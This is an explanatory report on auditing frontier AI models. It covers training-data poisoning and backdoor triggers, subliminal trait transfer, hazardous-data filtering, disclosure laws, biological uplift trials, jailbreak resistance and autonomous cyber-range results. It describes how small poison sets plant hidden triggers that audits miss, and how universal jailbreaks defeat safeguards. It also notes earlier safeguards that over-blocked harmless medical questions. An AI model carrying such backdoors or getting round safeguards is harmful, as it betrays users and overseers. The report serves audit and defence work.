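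In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely changes with the size of the model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter about 0.27% of one widely used corpus by editing Wikipedia.

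The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the number of harmless examples a hundredfold made little difference to the attack's success.

These experiments do not show that 250 documents could compromise a released frontier model, because frontier models are larger and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive a developer's safety training. Even so, an auditor can't dismiss an attack just because the planted text is a tiny fraction of the data.

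Random sampling is a poor way to find so few documents. Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and the auditor examines one million of them at random. Each poisoned document has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 250 are left out is about 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%. The auditor has only about a 22% chance of drawing even one.

To raise this to 95%, the auditor needs a sampling fraction *f* for which (1 − *f*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05. That gives *f* ≈ 0.0119, or about 12 million documents. For a corpus the size of OLMo's, it would be about 38 million. Reading 12 million documents at one a minute would take a person almost 23 years without a break, so a program would have to do it.

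An auditor who samples a poisoned document might still not recognise it. A page of gibberish would stand out, but a planted forum post might look like any other. An auditor who knows the trigger can use an index to find every copy in seconds. Without the trigger, the auditor could list unusual phrases that occur a few hundred times, but the list would also include many innocent phrases. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 attack in which a model learned responses to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those prompts would not have revealed the attack.

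### Traits that a reader cannot see

An auditor could read every word of the training data and still miss some problems. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025 that they named subliminal learning (summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, or gave it some other trait, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the teacher's trait. For example, it might say that cats were its favourite animal.

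Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers dispute how far the effect extends to other kinds of training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If this is right, training that changes all the weights may carry less risk. The OpenAI results are hard to interpret because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

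A fondness for cats is harmless, but an auditor who searched those numbers for a harmful trait would have the same difficulty, because the numbers don't mention it. Records of the data's origin are more useful. If a developer trained a student model on text from another model, the auditor can ask which model wrote the text and under what instructions, examine that model, and compare the student's behaviour before and after training.

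### Checking that hazardous text is gone

Some developers try to prevent misuse by removing hazardous science from the training data before pretraining. This has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can largely undo refusal training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune.

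An auditor can test the filter by feeding it documents that experts have judged hazardous and counting how many get through. The test should include the same content in unfamiliar formats. *Deep Ignorance* gives instructions for using a language model to rewrite a dense scientific text as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam while keeping its technical content. A filter that had learned to recognise only the style of journal articles might let both through.

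The auditor should also sample what the filter let through, although a clean sample may prove little. If experts read 10,000 random documents and find nothing hazardous, they can say with 95% confidence that hazardous documents make up less than about 0.03% of the corpus. A corpus of one billion documents could still contain up to about 300,000 hazardous ones.

Testing the model can reveal leaks that both checks missed. A poor score on questions about the filtered subject is ambiguous, so the auditor can fine-tune the model on a small set of related texts and then ask about details that those texts don't contain. If the model then gets these details right, it probably learned them in pretraining, and the filter failed. A similar model trained on unfiltered data would be a useful comparison, but only the developer is likely to have one. Even a perfect filter wouldn't prevent a model with web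 access from finding and reading a hazardous paper.

### What developers must publish

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, on a form that the European Commission designed. This rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), asks for:

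- the amount of each type of data, in one of three bands
- the name of any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type
- the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, down to the top 10% of domains (less for small companies)
- the models that generated any synthetic data, and a general description of measures against illegal content

The bands are so wide that a developer with 2 billion tokens of text would tick the same box as one with 9 trillion. For commercially licensed data, the developer only has to state that it has licences and what type of content they cover. The form has no dedicated field for hazardous science, leaked test questions or signs of poisoning, so it is of little use for most of what an auditor needs to check. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds that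 the AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but will not check whether the developer used a particular work. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Compliance started slowly. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grew out of that work, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to still need one. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, a public Swiss model, got an A and an A+. These grades measure the quality of the summaries, but the graders cannot see the training data, so a carefully completed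 but false summary could still score well.

In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the public summary form calls for them. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used, so outsiders could not look up the pages. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information later that month.

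California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training data across twelve categories, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes how little these summaries can reveal. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether their works are included. Orr doubts that longer lists would be enough, because they would not explain why a company chose some data and left out other data. An auditor could investigate those decisions through internal documents and staff interviews.

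Even these summaries face a legal challenge. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

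### Inspection in lawsuits

Copyright lawsuits have given some outsiders access to the data itself. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company that their lawyers and experts could examine training data in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes but not bring recording devices or copy the data. This arrangement is close to the secure room that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors, but the inspectors were looking for evidence about their clients' books, and confidentiality rules limited what they could tell the public.

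In its case against OpenAI, The New York Times searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that the company provided. In November 2024, the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from one machine, apparently by accident, and that the newspaper's team had to redo much of the work. An auditor who works on a developer's computers runs the same risk, so the access agreement should let the auditor keep a separate copy of the queries and results.

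## Measuring biological uplift and the safeguards against it

Even a developer that filters hazardous science out of its training data has to find out how much the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so auditors rely on knowledge tests, expert scoring of plans that people write with the model's help, and randomised trials in which beginners do harmless laboratory work with or without a model.

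### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Suppose a share *p*₀ of people succeed at a task with only the internet, and a share *p*₁ succeed when they also have the model. Uplift can mean the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. A rise from 5% to 10% is a difference of five percentage points and a ratio of 2. A rise from 0.001% to 0.002% also has a ratio of 2 but adds only one success per 100,000 people.

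The difference matters more for risk than the ratio does. The expected additional harm is the difference multiplied by the number of people who try and by the harm that each success would do. The ratio can't be used to calculate this without an estimate of the unaided success rate, *p*₀, which nobody knows for a weapon. Researchers report ratios anyway, partly because a ratio measured on a harmless task might carry over to a weapon, although no trial can check that assumption.

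Ratios also show how small gains can build up over a long process. Suppose a weapon takes five steps, a novice has a 20% chance of completing each, and a model raises this to 28%, a ratio of 1.4. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.032% to 0.17%, a ratio of 5.4. The difference is still only 0.14 percentage points, or 1.4 extra successes per 1,000 attempts. Real steps are not independent, because someone who is good at one is probably good at the next. An auditor therefore can't simply multiply the results of separate tasks.

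### Knowledge tests

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full version has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image.

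In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the experts averaged 22.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average. A low score used to be some evidence that a model was safe, but models now exceed the threshold so easily that the test can't help decide whether the next one is more dangerous. Small differences between scores also mean little. When Anthropic recently updated its software for running the test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

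The Beam report's figure for Beam isn't comparable with Anthropic's because it covers only the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The report also describes the newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers mainly pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Its subject is more relevant to the danger, but it still tests knowledge.

A worse problem with some tests is that a good score may not mean the model's output would work. One SecureBio test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks manufacturers run on their orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five scoring criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because the automatic scoring may reject valid designs and pass designs that would not function biologically.

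### Plans that experts score

A planning exercise tests skills that are hard to measure with separate questions, such as choosing between approaches and noticing that one step makes a later one impossible. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence to develop scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

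The biology experts' median score was 2, and none gave a 4. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it 0. With so few raters and so much disagreement, a different panel might have given noticeably different scores.

Another exercise used a defensive task, giving five teams 16 hours to plan a response to an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team had a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using language models. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease experts scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

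Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. This is plausible, but every team had the model, so the exercise had no *p*₀ and could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this was a guess that the exercise did not test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In it, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, tried to learn laboratory skills without human guidance (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

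An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

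The main measure, registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | +17.2 points | 1.28 |

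On the main measure, the group with models did no better than the group without. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. The difference for growing cells was significant among people who attended regularly, but this comparison is less reliable because leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

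Hong and colleagues then broke the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any positive effect at about 85%. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it uses much more of the data, and "probably a modest benefit" seems a fairer summary of the trial than "no effect".

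### Why 153 people were too few

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, many more than did. With so few successes, even a large ratio between the groups' success rates is hard to detect.

Suppose 5% of people succeed unaided and a model doubles this to 10%. With 75 people in each group, a trial would produce about four successes in one and seven or eight in the other. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about

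√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 75] ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. By the usual two-sided 5% standard, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, which here is about 8.4 points. The true difference is only 5 points, so the trial would reach significance only when chance exaggerated the effect. That would happen about 21% of the time. Four times out of five, a trial of this size would miss a real doubling.

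Researchers commonly aim for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

If all 860 people attended 39 four-hour sessions, the trial would take about 134,000 hours of participants' time. Active Site used a one-sided test, which detects an increase more easily than a two-sided test does. Even so, Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

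A trial needs fewer participants if it measures a step that more people can complete. If half of novices managed the step unaided, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 70% with the same power. But a step that half of novices can manage is probably not what stops people from making weapons.

A trial may find no significant difference even if the model does give uplift. To support a claim that a model does not materially help novices, the trial must be precise enough to rule out any uplift above the agreed maximum. Suppose the developer had promised that its model would not double the success rate. The 95% range for the ratio on Active Site's main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could neither confirm nor refute the promise.

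### How high scores and weak uplift can both be true

Some of the mid-2025 models used in the trial beat most virologists on a separate test of troubleshooting questions. That result is compatible with the novices' failure in the laboratory, because the test compared models with experts on the same well-formed questions, while the trial compared novices who had a model with novices who had search engines and YouTube.

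Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, which details matter, or when an answer is wrong. Anthropic's later work with Mythos 5.1 supports this explanation. Its testers found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors into their plans.

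Some laboratory skills are also hard to convey in text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Models can interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded any.

Mistakes also matter more in a long procedure than on a test. A model that answers nine questions in ten correctly gets an excellent test score, but if a procedure depends on ten such answers and the user can't spot the mistakes, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When participants assembled DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

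Participants may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training beforehand, and better elicitation might have produced more useful help. However, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't rule out poor use as an explanation, because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, and struggling participants may have asked for more help.

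The trial may also overstate or understate the real danger. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one process. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks to learn laboratory biology. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

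### Results with newer models

By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, developers had replaced most of the models it had tested. GovAI says that rigorous long trials do not fit commercial release schedules and suggests running new ones every six months, mainly to check whether the faster tests are still a good guide. It considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost.

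*In silico* trials, which take place on a computer, are quicker. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on several sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models did better, and on some tasks they beat experts. This result does not contradict Active Site's, because the tasks were done on a computer. Together, the two results suggest that models help novices much more with questions and analysis than with physical work.

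Anthropic ran a similar trial on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in which participants wrote a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the relevant part of that model's system card, gives scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with an older model. The improvement is large, but a protocol with four critical failures would presumably still not work unless someone noticed and fixed them.

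To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic again ran exercises in which teams had 16 hours to produce a plan. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card. In one exercise, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

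The participants' opinions deserve some caution. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, people who had models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. A 16-hour exercise that ends with a written plan doesn't give participants time to find out whether the plan works.

Anthropic judges these results against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though Anthropic isn't certain that it has. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2 because its original ideas are weak, its judgement is poor, and it makes mistakes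 that only an expert would catch. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed it. An outside auditor would have the same complaint, because auditors need the criterion before seeing the results. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability before users discovered it.

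### One model, two sets of safeguards

Once a developer assumes that its model could help a novice, the argument for releasing it depends on safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

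The weights are equally capable in Fable and Mythos, but the risks differ. Members of the public can misuse Fable only if they get past its safeguards. Someone who wanted to misuse Mythos would have to pass the vetting, take over an approved account or already work for an approved organisation. An auditor of Mythos would therefore spend more time on how Anthropic checks applicants and how it responds when an approved user behaves suspiciously. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

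Testing only Fable would underestimate what the weights can do, so testers need a helpful-only model. Anthropic used one for much of its biological testing of Mythos 5.1, but it was an earlier copy and still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. The company does not believe this affected its conclusions. An outside auditor could check by comparing the earlier and final copies on harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and by fine-tuning away the remaining refusals.

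Even the version names can be misleading. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models describes Mythos in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having safeguards more permissive than Fable's. An auditor would have to establish which filters were active in each test.

An auditor also cannot judge Fable's safeguards from its ordinary benchmark scores. On one set of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The small gap shows that the safeguards rarely interfere with this kind of research. To find out whether they stop a determined attacker, testers have to attack the safeguards themselves.

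### How long the safeguards hold

A "universal jailbreak" is a method that reliably gets a model to answer the kinds of question its safeguards should block. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts take to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

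Seven hours of skilled work would deter many people who might casually misuse a model, and it gives the company time to notice and block a suspicious account. But an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If that person publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort until the company fixes the flaw. An auditor should therefore also measure how quickly the company detects attacks and fixes flaws.

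Failed attacks can also yield a useful estimate. Suppose ten teams each spend 20 hours attacking a product and none defeats it. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it is below about 3/200, or 1.5% per hour. The average time to a successful attack would then be at least 67 hours for people of similar skill. The chance is unlikely to stay constant, because testers learn as they work, and the estimate would not apply to attackers with better tools.

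The auditor also needs to check the quality of the answers a successful attack produces, since some may be vague or wrong. Testers can ask the helpful-only model the same questions and have experts compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the answers obtained through the attack are much worse, the safeguards still provide some protection.

These measurements fit into the earlier risk calculation. If a share *s* of would-be attackers get past the safeguards, the expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀). In the five-step example, where the model added 1.4 successes per 1,000 attempts, safeguards that stopped 90% of people would cut the increase to 0.14. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who can defeat the safeguards are likely to be more capable in the laboratory too.

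For models it treats as having reached CB-1, Anthropic lists several safeguards: classifiers that check conversations as they happen, controls on who is exempt from them, payments to outsiders who report flaws, rapid responses to new attacks, and security against theft of the weights. With these in place, it considers the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons low but "not negligible". Auditors testing that claim have to examine each safeguard and check whether one failure, such as a stolen employee account, could defeat several at once.

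Safeguards also block legitimate work. When Fable 5 flagged a biology question as too risky, the product switched to a less capable model, including for people asking about symptoms or their own blood test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The update should make the product much more useful to doctors and students, but results from earlier attack tests no longer describe the safeguards in use. An auditor would need to repeat those tests, alongside a set of harmless questions, to find out whether the new filters let dangerous requests through more often.

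## Measuring cyber capability

Testers can stage a computer break-in safely, unlike a biological attack, by letting a model attack a computer they own. Cyber tests can therefore be much closer to a real attack than a virology exam is to a biological one. They still carry some risk, since the Hugging Face breach began in one. The tests range from short puzzles to simulated companies that take a model most of a day to work through.

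### Puzzles and real software

The simplest test is a "capture the flag" puzzle. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them. The easiest level has 18 puzzles, for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest has 8, which usually require ten years of experience in the field.

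No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model also solved the six longest puzzles on every attempt. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. Once a model always passes a test, the test can't distinguish it from a better model.

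Puzzles also give the model a hint, because it can assume that a weakness exists. Tests on real software remove some of this help. In one kind, the model gets a publicly known flaw and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on such a test, ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that collects OpenAI's figures. The newer flaws may have been harder, so Astra's lower score doesn't show how much of its perfect score came from memory.

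The other kind of challenge gives the model a goal and current, off-the-shelf software in which nobody has planted a vulnerability. The security company Irregular ran 226 such challenges with OpenAI and described them in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Successes are easy to verify, but a model may fail only because there was no vulnerability to find.

Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predictions were evidently unreliable in the middle of the scale. A safety policy that took effect when a model solved half the "Hard" challenges would depend on those unreliable predictions.

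### Simulated company networks

Real attacks require many actions in sequence across many machines. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model has to work through without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI counts the steps a model completes as well as the runs it finishes. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment.

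Both contain weaknesses planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, has none. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building it to represent a company doing sensitive research. Without a planted route, there are no fixed steps to count, so a run succeeds only if the model gains administrative control of the research systems.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | Other results | Tokens per run |
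| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps on average | Up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average | Up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | | Up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | | Up to 100 million |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | First model to finish it | Up to 100 million |
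| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Median 42.6 hours, $429 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours, $168 | Median 73.1 million used |

The results for the newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault.

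Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. This widely reported figure appears, rounded to five hours, in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

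The Zero Energy range was meant to stay difficult for a while, but the first time AISI used it, two of the three models tested finished it in every completed run. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported in July that it had the best result on another range, The Last Ones. Neither range is a good way to rank these three models, because a range tends to be either manageable or out of reach for a given model.

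### Why small gains change the verdict

The arithmetic of chained steps explains some of this. As in the five-step weapon example, small gains at each step multiply. For a 32-step range with independent steps, a model's reliability per step has these effects:

- at 95% per step, 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, so the model finishes 19% of runs
- at 98% per step, 0.98³² ≈ 0.52, so it finishes 52%

An auditor who required models to finish half their runs would reach opposite verdicts on two models whose success rates on each step differ by three percentage points. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% would raise the completion rate from 3% to 72%, which is one reason long tests saturate so suddenly.

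Real steps are not equally hard. A model with the same chance of success at every step would need a chance of about 95.3% to average 16 steps, as Opus 4.6 did, and would finish about one run in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. That could be bad luck, since such a model would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. But AISI also observed that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so a few difficult steps probably account for many of the failures. An auditor should report where the runs stopped, because a model stuck on one step may need only one new skill to finish.

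Retries raise the completion rate even more than small gains in skill do. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish 32 steps in fewer than one run in a thousand if it had a single try per step. With two independent tries per step, it would succeed at each step 96% of the time and finish 27% of runs. With three, it would finish 77%. The tester largely determines how many tries a model gets.

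### Elicitation

A tester chooses the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. Each choice can raise the score without any change to the model.

**Tools.** A language model produces text, so it needs a "harness", software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models, so anyone relying on the first ranking would have badly underestimated them. Long tests also need a way around the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary.

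An attacker who can make repeated attempts may need to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, but attempts at the same task are rarely independent. On a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze. If every task had been equally hard for it, four attempts would have solved about 96%. Sol mostly kept failing the same tasks, so an auditor has to measure the effect of repeated attempts by running them, because it can't be calculated from one score.

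**Token budget.** A model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's replies all count towards its token budget. Testers used to stop early because older models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

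AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens).

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling would add an average of about 5.4 points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The gains must eventually stop because no score can exceed 100%, but McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined were still improving on AISI's puzzles at the 50-million-token limit, so the scores at that limit are lower bounds.

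On long tests, the token budget can determine whether a model succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with a larger budget. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a fixed low limit makes progress look slower than it is.

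Bigger budgets don't help on every task. On a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues found that every model they tried stopped improving within the usual budget. Persistence probably helps on cyber tasks because the model can check its work by running a program and seeing whether it did what was intended.

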